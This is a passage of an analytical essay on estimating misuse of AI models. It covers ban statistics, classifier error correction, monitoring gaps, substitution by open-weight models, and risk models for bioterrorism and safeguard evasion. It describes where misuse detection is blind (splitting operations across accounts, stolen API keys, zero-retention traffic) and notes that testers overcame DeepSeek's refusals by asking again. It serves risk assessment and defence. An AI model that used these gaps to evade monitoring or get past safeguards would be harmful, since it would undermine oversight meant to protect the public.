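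Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans in each half-year. Its *Platform Security* (2025) gives 1.1 million for the second half of 2024, and *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) gives 690,000 for the first half of 2025. The January 2026 edition of *System Trust and Reporting* gives 1.45 million for the second half of 2025, and the July 2026 edition gives 11.4 million for the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months.

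The eightfold rise in banned accounts does not establish that misuse grew eightfold. The 2025 edition lists only Usage Policy violations as grounds for a ban. Both 2026 editions add breaches of the terms of service and of the rules on which countries Anthropic serves, so an account can be counted without anyone having tried to cause harm. The wider wording was already in place in January, so it does not by itself explain the later jump. More users, stricter enforcement, better detection or a few operators opening accounts in bulk could also have caused the jump, and the totals do not separate these causes.

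A rate also needs a denominator, such as the number of active accounts, and the ban total comes without one. Even with a denominator, the rate would be per account rather than per person, and one person can open thousands of accounts. Tamkin and colleagues describe a network of automated accounts that used the free version of Claude to produce spam for search engines. Banning such a network adds many bans to the total but removes perhaps only one actor.

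Appeals give a limited idea of how many bans were mistakes. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, about 11% of the appeals but only 0.4% of all bans. The true share of mistaken bans could be higher than 0.4%, since innocent users may not bother to appeal, but far below 11%, since people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. In the second half of 2024, about 4% of appeals succeeded. The rise since then might mean more mistakes, a more generous review or a different set of people appealing.

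### Which conversations the developer can read

Counting misuse directly requires examining conversations, and developers delete many of them quickly. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days when other companies' software uses its models. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company keeps prompts and replies from its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models, for at least 30 days and then deletes them unless a safety investigation or the law requires otherwise. Anthropic keeps consumers' chats longer, but if a user deletes a chat, the company removes it from its systems within 30 days.

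Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* allows the company to keep flagged conversations longer than others, storing their text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. Anthropic applies the same limits to commercial customers. This makes old records a biased sample. If a developer runs a better classifier on last year's traffic to find out what the old one missed, much of the unflagged traffic will be gone, and what remains will consist disproportionately of conversations the old classifier flagged. To measure its past detection rate, a developer has to review a random sample of unflagged conversations before deleting them.

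Usage records don't include the text of some traffic. Under an arrangement called zero data retention, the developer discards the text as soon as it has processed each request. OpenAI offers this to approved business customers, with exceptions for some features and for suspected child abuse images. Classifiers can still check each request as it arrives, but they can't compare it with last week's requests or with those from another account.

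Both companies accept that this comparison matters. Anthropic introduced its 30-day rule because, it said, some misuse can be detected only across many requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported OpenAI's alternative, called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that automated systems look for patterns across a customer's related interactions, while the text stays in storage the customer controls or is encrypted under the customer's keys. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert. Anthropic has since announced a similar scheme, described in its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, in which flags go directly to the customer and Anthropic's staff need not review anything.

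These schemes may well catch misuse that checks on single requests would miss, but they make misuse harder to count. OpenAI could add up its alerts, but unless customers chose to share the conversations behind them, it could not check how many were false alarms. Under Anthropic's scheme, the customer's own staff would know which flags were real, and an overall count would depend on them reporting the results. An assessor should therefore ask what share of traffic a published figure covers. The section on reporting and checking addresses whether outsiders should be able to examine the rest.

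### Analysing conversations in bulk

Anthropic's Clio system lets researchers study use without reading millions of chats. A language model first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Clio then groups similar summaries into clusters, and a model writes a title and description for each. Clio drops clusters with too few conversations or accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which examines how someone could extract private information from such summaries, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example. Finally, another model removes any cluster description that still contains private information.

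In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. The researchers estimated that analysing 100,000 conversations costs about $49, which makes it practical to examine the whole pattern of use and notice kinds of misuse for which nobody had built a classifier. Clio exposed the spam network this way by showing that many accounts were asking for search keywords on the same topic, although none of the conversations broke the rules on its own.

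The privacy rules that make Clio's results publishable would also remove the rarest misuse. For safety work, Anthropic turns off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace results to accounts. Even then, Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. It also cannot prove that a behaviour is absent or establish what a user intended. Their published results exclude business customers.

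Clio can help reveal errors in other classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, then compared the average rating in each cluster with the share that Anthropic's classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. The classifiers had wrongly flagged help with job applications, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. They had flagged too few conversations in other clusters, including 60% in one about writing an uncensored violent and sexual novel and only 31% in one about unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes.

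If every conversation in those two clusters broke the rules, the classifiers missed 40% of the misuse in one and 69% in the other. The true rates may be lower, because the clusters could include acceptable conversations and the rating came from a model. Still, a classifier can perform very differently on two kinds of misuse that look closely related, so an assessor should not use a figure measured on one kind in an estimate for another.

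### Correcting the count for classifier errors

Two numbers describe a classifier's errors. Sensitivity is the share of harmful conversations that it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless conversations that it correctly leaves alone. The flagged rate, the share of all conversations that it flags, is a mixture of correct flags and false alarms:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

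Solving for the true rate, the share of conversations that really are harmful, gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Take 10 million conversations, of which 1,000 are harmful, and a classifier with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 9,989,001 | 9,999,000 |
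| All | 10,799 | 9,989,201 | 10,000,000 |

Only 7.4% of the flagged conversations are actually misuse. The classifier wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand, but there are so many harmless conversations that false flags outnumber correct ones by more than twelve to one. Someone who reported all 10,799 flags as misuse would overstate it nearly elevenfold. The formula converts the flagged rate of 0.10799% into a true rate of 0.01%, which is the correct 1,000 conversations.

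The correction works only if the specificity is accurate to a tiny fraction of a percentage point. Suppose the developer believes it is 99.95% when it is really 99.9%. The formula then gives (0.0010799 − 0.0005) / 0.7995, or about 0.0725%, which is about 7,250 harmful conversations, roughly seven times the true number. If the developer instead believes the specificity is 99.89%, the formula gives a negative number of harmful conversations.

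Measuring specificity this precisely takes a lot of work. If the developer checked a million conversations it knew were harmless and found 1,000 false alarms, chance alone would give the measured specificity a 95% margin of error of about 0.006 percentage points either way. In the example, the estimated number of harmful conversations would range from roughly 200 to 1,800.

Having people read a random sample of the flags usually works better. If they read 1,000 of the 10,799 and judged 74 to be real, the developer could estimate 800 real flags overall, then divide by the sensitivity of 80% to get 1,000 cases of misuse. Sampling error would put the range at about 780 to 1,220, which is much narrower and takes far less reading. The estimate depends on reviewers judging intent correctly and being able to see the text, which they can't do for customers who keep it private.

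Sensitivity is harder to estimate. The 200 missed conversations are among almost 10 million unflagged ones, about one in 50,000, so a reviewer who read 10,000 of those at random would probably find none. Developers can instead test a classifier on harmful conversations they wrote themselves or caught earlier, but this overstates sensitivity if real attempts are less obvious than the test cases. A gap in coverage, like the one in biological filters described in a later section, further lowers sensitivity across all traffic.

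The detection rate is lower than the classifier's sensitivity because cases are also missed at other stages. If the developer can examine 70% of the conversations in which misuse occurs, its classifier flags 80% of the misuse in those conversations, and investigators confirm 90% of the correct flags, the detection rate is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 50%. Dividing the number of confirmed cases by 80% instead would underestimate the number of attempts.

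### What zero cases prove

A developer may search its records for a serious kind of misuse and find nothing. How reassuring this is depends on how many conversations it checked and how it checked them. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no cases in a random sample of n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on p of approximately 3/n. Finding no cases in a sample of 100,000 therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, a rate above about 3 in 100,000. Traffic of 10 million conversations could still include up to about 300 cases.

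This bound assumes that the reviewers would recognise every case. If they miss half, it doubles to 6 in 100,000, or 600 cases in 10 million. The bound also applies only to the traffic that was sampled, so finding no cases in consumers' chats doesn't limit how high the rate of misuse could be among business customers.

An upper bound of 300 conversations may be low enough to rule out a serious problem with a common crime, but not with a weapon that could kill thousands of people, where one competent group is enough to cause concern. If 12 of the 10 million conversations came from such a group, a random sample of 100,000 would miss all of them about 89% of the time. For harms this rare, searching all the traffic with a classifier is better than sampling, but the conclusion then depends on the classifier's sensitivity, and the developer may have had few real cases on which to measure it.

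Even this calculation is impossible when a zero comes from a collection of case studies. Anthropic's September 2026 report found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models. This may be because of safeguards, which Anthropic says greatly reduce the models' ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. But Anthropic says Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were designated Covered Models on June 9, 2026, so the report covers less than three months of them, and only approved partners could use Mythos 5. Anthropic gives no sample size or detection rate from which outsiders could estimate how much misuse its investigators might have missed.

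### Misleading trends

An increase in recorded misuse can come entirely from better monitoring. If 1,000 attempts occur each year and the detection rate rises from 20% to 60%, confirmed cases rise from 200 to 600. To separate this effect from real growth, a developer can run the old classifier alongside the new one for a while, or apply the new one to a stored random sample from the earlier period. Ban totals and case studies published without either check are weak evidence of a trend.

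Detection methods also affect which kinds of misuse appear in the records. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for child sexual abuse material. Matching uploaded files against known abuse images produced 12,614 of them. Another 2,018 came from a classifier for images not seen before, and 193 concerned grooming, trafficking and similar conduct. Known images may be the most common problem, but they are also by far the easiest to recognise with certainty, so these counts don't measure how common each of the three is in actual use.

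When an actor splits an operation among several accounts, each account may show too little of it to look harmful, which lowers the detection rate. If the developer does link the accounts, one operation leads to many bans, so a count of bans overstates the number of operations. Stolen credentials cause another error, because the misuse appears in the records under the credentials' legitimate owner. Anthropic describes a campaign against European political parties and media that ran for a month entirely on stolen keys, the codes that give customers' software access to a model. A count of suspicious customers would have included the victims of the theft instead of the attacker.

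A fall in recorded misuse can be just as misleading. If half the actors move from a hosted model to an open-weight one, the developer's count halves even if they cause as much harm as before. An assessor could easily mistake this change of tools for a reduction in misuse and credit the safeguards with it. The move matters when estimating the hosted model's marginal risk, since the actors no longer use that model, but it may make no difference to the harm to society.

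### How long providers' records will stay informative

*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, an essay on cyber threat intelligence, considers developers' logs the clearest and most detailed evidence of how attackers use AI, but expects them to become less informative. It says attackers would leave hosted models if open-weight models became about as cost-effective, if safeguards on hosted models became too restrictive, or if most attacks no longer needed the best models. Attackers can also use several companies' models in one operation, so each company sees only part of it. The companies that hold the records also choose what to publish based on their own interests.

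The main reason to expect attackers to keep using hosted models is that the best ones may remain clearly more capable for some tasks. Anthropic's September report gives this some support. State-linked groups were still using Claude in 2026, and criminals went to considerable trouble to steal access to it, which suggests that free models were not an adequate substitute. One Russian-speaking actor attacked about thirty AI companies in four days in a failed attempt to get a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released.

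This evidence is biased because Anthropic's records include only attackers who used Claude and omit any who had already left. The cases show that hosted models still attract some capable attackers, but they don't show what share of attackers that is. The logs will probably also stay useful for longer for some paths to misuse than for others. An espionage group that wants to find unknown flaws in security software has a reason to seek the strongest model available. The invoice fraudsters need a plausible letter, and a free model may already write one well enough.

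If the logs become less informative, assessors will have to rely more on evidence from outside them. Incident forensics, the investigation of an attack after it has happened, starts from the victim, so it can reveal attacks made with any model. Malicious software sometimes contains requests to a language model. LAMEHUG, for example, uses one to write new code during the attack. Investigators have also occasionally gained access to attackers' servers and found the instructions the attackers gave to an AI agent.

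Forensic evidence also misses some misuse. The essay cites a US Justice Department finding that only 15% of cybercrime is reported to law enforcement, and many investigations don't go deep enough to establish whether the attacker used AI. The signs are often indirect, such as commands that arrive faster than a person could type them, and attackers have reasons to hide them. As models get better at concealing their part in an attack, investigators may recognise AI in a smaller share of cases even while its use increases.

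Underground forums and markets show what criminals want, what they pay and which tools they recommend. Dupont and colleagues, whose study the essay summarises, analysed criminals' discussions from January to July 2025. They found that criminals actively debated which models to use and were generally sceptical about how much AI helped with attacks. Models have improved since, so the scepticism may have faded. Much of what people sell on forums is poor, and the most skilled groups seldom discuss their methods there. People who discuss a tool also may not use it in an attack, so forums are better evidence of interest in a kind of misuse than of the number of attempts.

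The most useful step is to combine these sources with the logs, as Google can. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers misuse of other companies' AI tools as well as Gemini, and notes that the group compares Gemini's logs with forensic evidence from real incidents. A developer can also use such a comparison to estimate its detection rate. Suppose banks and police, working only from victims' records, identify 40 invoice frauds attempted with a model, and the developer had already caught 10 of them. Its detection rate is then about 25%. If it caught 500 attempts that year, the total was about 2,000, the figure assumed in the earlier example.

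With only 40 cases, sampling error alone means the detection rate could be from about 14% to 40%, which puts the total at roughly 1,250 to 3,500 attempts. At the earlier figure of $550 in added harm per attempt, that is $0.7 million to $1.9 million a year. The method also assumes that the police are as likely to learn of an attempt the developer caught as one it missed. If both mostly catch careless groups, the overlap between their cases will be too large and the estimate of attempts too low. The estimate will be too high if the developer's bans stop frauds before victims can report them, because that reduces the overlap.

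## Working out what the model added

In the invoice example, each attempt made with the model steals an expected $800. The same group would have stolen an expected $250 per attempt without it, so the model adds $550 of expected harm per attempt. Usage data could show that the fraudsters asked for a letter, and sometimes that a clerk paid, but not whether the clerk would also have paid after a worse letter. To work out the model's contribution, the assessor also needs to estimate what the same people would have achieved without it, which is called the counterfactual.

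### Choosing the comparison

"Without the model" can mean several things, and the assessor has to choose one before estimating anything. The table shows four comparisons for the invoice group, which makes 2,000 attempts a year and succeeds 32 times with the model. The chances are again invented, and the last two steps of the path are unchanged.

| What the group would use instead | Chance of finding the firm and clerk | Chance of a convincing message | Thefts anyway | Thefts added | Added harm a year |
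|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.5 | 0.1 | 10 | 22 | $1.1 million |
| A search engine with AI-written answers | 0.6 | 0.1 | 12 | 20 | $1 million |
| The developer's model from last year | 0.6 | 0.15 | 18 | 14 | $700,000 |
| The best open-weight model | 0.7 | 0.18 | 25 | 7 | $340,000 |

The added harm is more than three times as large in the first row as in the last, although the model and the fraud are the same. A government that wants to know how AI has affected invoice fraud needs the first row. The second row shows what the group would gain by switching from ordinary web searches to the model. A developer deciding whether a new release increases the harm would look at the third row, if last year's model is still available. The last row is the best guide to what would happen if the developer blocked the group from using the model.

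Comparing each model only with the one before can hide a large total rise, because each step may look modest. A fixed baseline avoids this. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses one in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The threshold concerns work for which a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists, and the policy's example of "otherwise" is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline works well for tracking the total rise, but over time it becomes a worse guide to what a restriction would prevent, because fewer people each year would fall back on a model that old.

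The alternative must also be one that this actor would use. The invoice fraudsters only type prompts into existing services, so they are unlikely to run an open-weight model on rented computers. They could still use a website that runs one for them.

### Trials and case investigations

In an uplift trial, researchers decide what the comparison group gets. If they assign people at random, the groups should be about equally skilled, and a difference in results probably comes from the model. But the result holds only for the comparison they chose, and answering all four questions in the table would take four comparison groups.

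The comparison with the closest substitute is also the hardest to measure. Suppose researchers test only the message step and want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. To distinguish a success rate of 20% with the model from 10% with no AI, they need about 200 people per group. To distinguish 20% from 18% with the open-weight model, they need about 6,000 per group. Few trials will be that large, so assessors usually have to compare the two models on the same automated tasks, despite the weaknesses of such tests.

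Case investigations examine real attackers, targets and defences, but they have no control group. Anthropic concluded in its September 2026 report that a hacktivist, a set of criminals and a state espionage operator had each run campaigns that a year earlier would have needed many skilled people. Its investigators know a great deal about attacks and may well be right, but they did not observe a similar group working without AI. They were also describing cases chosen for being notable, in which the model probably contributed more than usual.

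The report defines uplift as "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI", which matches the first row of the table, so it is weaker evidence of what Claude added beyond other models. Several groups ran attack frameworks that anyone can download, such as PentAGI, and one had different AI models check its findings. If the framework already organises the work, the group may be able to swap the model fairly easily. Thefts of Claude access are only ambiguous evidence that substitutes were worse. As Anthropic points out, a stolen key also gives the thief free computing and cover, which would both be attractive even if another model were equally good.

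Banning a group from a model can partly make up for the missing control group. If victims' records show the group attacking just as many targets the next month with another model, the first model added little beyond what its substitutes offer. If the attacks stop, the model probably mattered more, although the group may also have stopped because it lost its saved work or was frightened off by the ban. The developer can't usually make this check alone, because its own records of the group end with the ban.

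### Speed, scale and depth

Anthropic's investigators look for uplift in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. The table gives a working definition of each, based on how they appear in the cases.

| | Meaning | What in a log would support it | What the investigator must judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | How quickly the actor gets from one stage to the next | Times of commands, from first access to theft | How long the same people would have taken by hand |
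| Scale | How many targets a given number of people can handle | Distinct targets, and sessions running in parallel | How many people share the accounts, and how many targets they would have tried anyway |
| Depth | How far the actor gets into a system or a hard technical problem | Custom tools written and debugged in the conversation, and the level of access reached | Whether the actor already had the skill or could have bought the tool |

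Speed is the easiest effect to document. In one case, an intruder went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. The log can show how long the attack took, but the uplift depends on whether a practised intruder with ordinary scripts would have needed four hours or four days. Greater speed adds harm only if it allows more attacks or lets the attacker get out before defenders respond.

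A model can add a lot of harm by letting attackers try more targets, even if it doesn't improve their chance of success on each one. For example, a lone attacker might try 4 targets a month by hand and 40 with a model, succeeding one time in ten either way. Successes would then rise from an average of 0.4 to 4 a month. A trial that gave each participant a single target would show no uplift, even though everything stolen in the 36 extra attempts is added harm.

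Estimating depth requires the most judgement from the investigator. A Chinese-speaking espionage group used Claude to find previously unknown flaws in security products, which seems beyond most attackers. But one member had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job, so some of the skill may have been the group's own. Conversations with the model can help settle this, because someone who has to ask what a stolen password opens is relying on the model more than someone who corrects its code. According to Anthropic, many of the criminals did not understand the systems they had entered and left the details to the AI.

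None of the three directly measures harm. Anthropic cautions that autonomy and severity are separate, and that in several of its most serious cases a person had directed every step. People still chose the targets, reviewed what the AI brought back and turned it into money. An attacker who breaks into ten times as many companies may therefore collect much less than ten times the money.

### Marginal and absolute risk

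Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), whose first edition appeared in February, discusses two levels of risk for each threat it covers. Marginal risk is what the company's systems add to the risk that other developers' systems already pose. Absolute risk is the risk the whole industry would pose if every developer had models and practices similar to Anthropic's. It therefore covers more than the harm from Anthropic's own models, and it can be lower than the industry's actual risk if other companies have weaker safeguards. Anthropic's scaling policy also uses "absolute risk" to mean the risk that remains after the company's safeguards.

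The February report covers chemical and biological weapons, automated research, and sabotage by AI systems, but has no category for cyberattacks or fraud. Its summary gives each threat one overall rating, such as "very low but not negligible", without separate ratings for marginal and absolute risk.

Marginal risk on its own has a serious flaw because it can miss harm that several models add together. Suppose ten developers offer equally good models and the invoice group can use any of them. Compared with a world without AI, the ten models together add 22 thefts a year. If any one developer withdrew its model, the group would switch to another and still commit 32 thefts. Each developer can therefore truthfully report a marginal risk of zero, and the 22 added thefts appear in nobody's assessment. Even if eight of the ten blocked the fraud completely, each of the remaining two could still report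 zero, because the group could switch to the other.

Absolute risk distinguishes the eight careful companies from the two careless ones. The models would add no thefts if every developer copied one of the careful companies, but 22 if every developer copied one of the careless ones.

The usual reply is that a developer should care about what its decision will change. If the group can switch within an afternoon, blocking it prevents almost nothing, while legitimate users may lose a useful service. Anthropic makes a broader form of this argument in its scaling policy. In an earlier version, the company committed to reducing the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. In the current version, it treats this as a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace,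 and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

The reply is a sound prediction about one company's decision when good substitutes exist, but it does not show that the resulting level of harm is acceptable. It also tends to treat the substitutes as fixed. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as an argument that takes into account the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", but the risk from a rival's hosted model is avoidable if the rival can be persuaded or required to add safeguards. If each of the ten developers treats the risks from the other nine as unavoidable, none has a reason to act first.

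Anthropic's policy is meant to limit this use of the argument. The company promises to acknowledge significant absolute risk even when its own marginal share is small. If it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and goes ahead partly because its marginal share is small, it must compare its models and safeguards with competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also set out the benefits of continuing and report what it did to encourage regulation. When the company relies heavily on the argument, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. These rules make the reasoning easier to inspect, but they are voluntary, and the company itself decides whether the absolute risk is high enough to trigger them.

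### How long a restriction matters

Open-weight models are the clearest example of an unavoidable substitute, because nobody can recall them or add safeguards to the copies. Restricting a hosted model can therefore keep its capabilities from people determined to misuse them at most until open-weight models catch up.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight model lagged the leading model by an average of four months from January to May 2026, based on an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. This test is generous because the open-weight model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in just 5% of resampled versions of the data. When the open-weight model had to have a strictly higher score, the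 lag grew to six months. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

The true gap may be wider. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more to the public ones. It also notes that the leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

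There are more direct measurements for cyberattacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as a Claude model released four months earlier. On simulated company networks, it matched one released almost seven months before it, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer such networks. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had lagged by six to ten months. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

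Price would not deter an attacker. AISI estimated that a long run on a simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models, compared with about $85 for the Claude models. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but the testers got it to comply by asking again.

The gap has not shrunk steadily. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 result that puts the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on cyber capabilities. The lag also varies by step. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding software flaws, slightly above the 83.8% of Anthropic's Mythos 5, but 54.4% on a test of building working attacks from flaws, where Mythos 5 scored 78%. An assessor should use the lag for the bottleneck step, not an average over all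 capabilities.

Suppose a developer completely blocks the invoice group from using a new model, and open-weight models match it after six months. If the model's advantage over them stays at $340,000 a year until then, the restriction prevents $170,000 of harm. If the advantage shrinks steadily to zero over those six months, the restriction prevents about $85,000. Someone who compared the model with no AI at all and ignored the six-month lag would credit the restriction with $1.1 million in the first year alone.

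This calculation covers a single model. As long as open-weight models trail the best hosted ones, a developer that guards every new release can keep the group several months behind. That delay does little to prevent invoice fraud if free models already write good enough letters. It can matter a lot against attackers looking for unknown software flaws, because defenders with access to the best hosted models can use the time to find and fix the same flaws. AISI calls this preparation time, and warns that its measurements don't predict how soon open-weight models will match the unusually large jump in cyber capability that two hosted models made in April 2026.

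Developers of open-weight models can add a little time themselves. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Two weeks is short compared with a lag of several months, and users can often remove the safeguards afterwards. Government reviews may miss these models. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risk covers some closed models but reportedly not yet open ones.

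Once a good substitute is freely available, most of the remaining ways to reduce harm lie outside the model. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) calls for investment in making biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out and easier to recover from, wherever the capability comes from. In invoice fraud, for example, the clerk can phone the supplier to check the request, which works whichever model wrote the letter.

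## Combining the evidence into one estimate

To combine test results and usage records into one estimate, an assessor needs a risk model, which is a set of formulas that connects the evidence to the expected harm. One published model converts the result of a laboratory trial into expected deaths from epidemics, and another converts tests of an AI assistant's safeguards into a yearly risk. Neither uses records of real misuse, though such records could supply or correct several of their inputs.

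### From a laboratory trial to expected deaths

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates how much the risk of an attack would rise if AI helped more people build viruses. The report, from the research organisation GovAI, covers individuals and groups of up to five who act without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. It counts an outbreak as an epidemic if more than 10,000 people die. The estimate multiplies six factors:

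expected deaths a year = A × L × O × R × E × D

Righetti estimates the first four separately for people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and others who could afford the equipment. The table gives today's central values and, after an arrow, the values Righetti assumes once AI has passed two tests. In the first, a randomised trial, the share of STEM graduates who can build an influenza virus in a laboratory within three months is ten percentage points higher with AI than without it. In the second, AI helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of security experts rates as satisfactory.

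| Factor | Biology doctorates | STEM graduates | Others | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: people with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million | Statistics on degrees and wealth |
| L: share able to build a virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% | Expert opinion, which varies widely |
| O: share of those who would also overcome practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% | Past plots and expert opinion |
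| R: people per million who would try in a year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 | Past plots, other rare violence and judgement |
| E: chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% | Largely private talks with experts |
| D: deaths in such an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | Records of natural epidemics |

For STEM graduates today, 20 million × 1% × 26% gives 52,000 people who could build a virus and overcome the practical obstacles. At a rate of 0.03 attacks per million people a year, they would carry out 0.0016 attacks a year. The other two groups bring the total to about 0.008 attacks a year. A fifth of the attacks become epidemics, so the chance of an epidemic is about 0.16% a year. Using the values after the arrows, the chance is about 1.1% a year.

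Righetti's own results, 0.15% and 1.05%, are slightly different because they come from a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for each factor from its range, multiplies the values together and repeats this 100,000 times. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. At about $8.75 million per life, a US government figure, the 12,000 added deaths amount to roughly $100 billion a year. If AI could also help identify new viruses able to cause an epidemic, Righetti's estimate rises to 52,000 deaths a year.

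These death figures are medians, the middle results of the simulation, whereas an expected value is a mean. The mean is much higher here because a few runs produce very large death tolls. The 90% range around today's median of 2,000 deaths is 146 to 35,000. If the results roughly follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the mean is about four times the median, both today and with the AI help. The mean is the right figure for weighing expected harm against the cost of safeguards.

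The trial would measure only one of the changes in the table, the rise in graduates' laboratory success from 1% to 11%. At the central values, that change alone accounts for about a third of the added risk. Righetti also assumes that AI would help the other two groups, and that twice as many graduates and others would try once success seemed more likely. Without this doubling, the added risk would be a little more than half as large, and no capability test can show whether the doubling would happen.

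The factors also reinforce each other. In Righetti's simulations, raising graduates' laboratory success to about 10% leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising their rate of willingness to one per million leaves them below 33,000. Making both changes raises them above 100,000 a year.

Only the number of people and the severity of epidemics rest on good data. For laboratory success, Righetti relies partly on a survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions), published in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). The respondents' answers differed by factors of hundreds or more. For willingness to try, the methods Righetti compared gave estimates from 0.00002 to 100 people per million a year. The 20% chance of an epidemic draws heavily on private conversations, so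 outsiders can't fully check it. Righetti's report also gives inconsistent figures for the share of STEM graduates who would overcome the practical obstacles, with 26% in its detailed tables, 33% in its summary and 50% in its text. Using 50% instead of 26% would nearly double the estimated risk from graduates.

Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave their own estimates. Their combined medians were close to Righetti's, with the annual chance of an epidemic rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. The reviewers had read a draft containing Righetti's estimates, so their agreement is weaker support than independent estimates would be. They also agreed with Righetti more on each level of risk than on the difference between them. The six experts' median rose from 5,000 deaths a year to 7,000, a difference of 2,000, which is a sixth of Righetti's figure for added deaths.

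Usage data could test the figures for willingness. If today's rates are applied to everyone in the three groups, including those unable to build such a weapon, they imply that two or three people a year worldwide spend at least a month trying to build one. With the doubling, the number would be about five. If one developer's investigators found a dozen unconnected people doing this in a year, the rates would be too low. Finding nobody would prove little, because such a small number of people could easily all have used another company's model or no AI at all.

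A developer could also use records of how long accounts pursue harmful projects to check estimates of how long people persist, allowing for projects that a ban cut short. Righetti estimates that of those who put in a month's effort, about a third continue for three months and 8% for a year. The survey's medians imply that 63% of successes among STEM graduates would come from people who kept going for at least a year. Many more people could therefore succeed if AI shortened the work to a few months.

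### From safeguard tests to yearly risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) focuses on safeguards, which Righetti's scenarios leave out. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated level. The paper's example is a hypothetical AI assistant that could give serious help to novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

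The developer first measures how long it takes to get round the safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests that someone trying to cause harm would need answered. A red team tries to get each answer from the guarded assistant, and the developer records the time taken. The developer then scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as the unguarded model's. If a tester's behaviour would have led to a ban, the developer adds the time needed to get a new account, which a separate team has estimated. The result is a curve, E(r), that gives the time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests.

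The "uplift model" then converts this time into harm. Its basic formula for the yearly risk is

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage per success, p(t) is the chance that someone who spends time t succeeds, and f(t) is the distribution of time people are willing to spend. The integral is therefore the average chance of success over everyone who tries.

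The developer calculates the risk once with p₀(t), the chance of success if the assistant did not exist, and again with p₂(t), the chance with the guarded assistant. The difference is the added harm. (The paper's formula for the risk without the assistant uses the curve for the unguarded model, which conflicts with its own definitions and is presumably a misprint.)

Nobody measures p₂(t) directly. Capability tests help experts estimate p₁(t), the chance with an unguarded assistant, and the developer then adds the delay from the safeguards:

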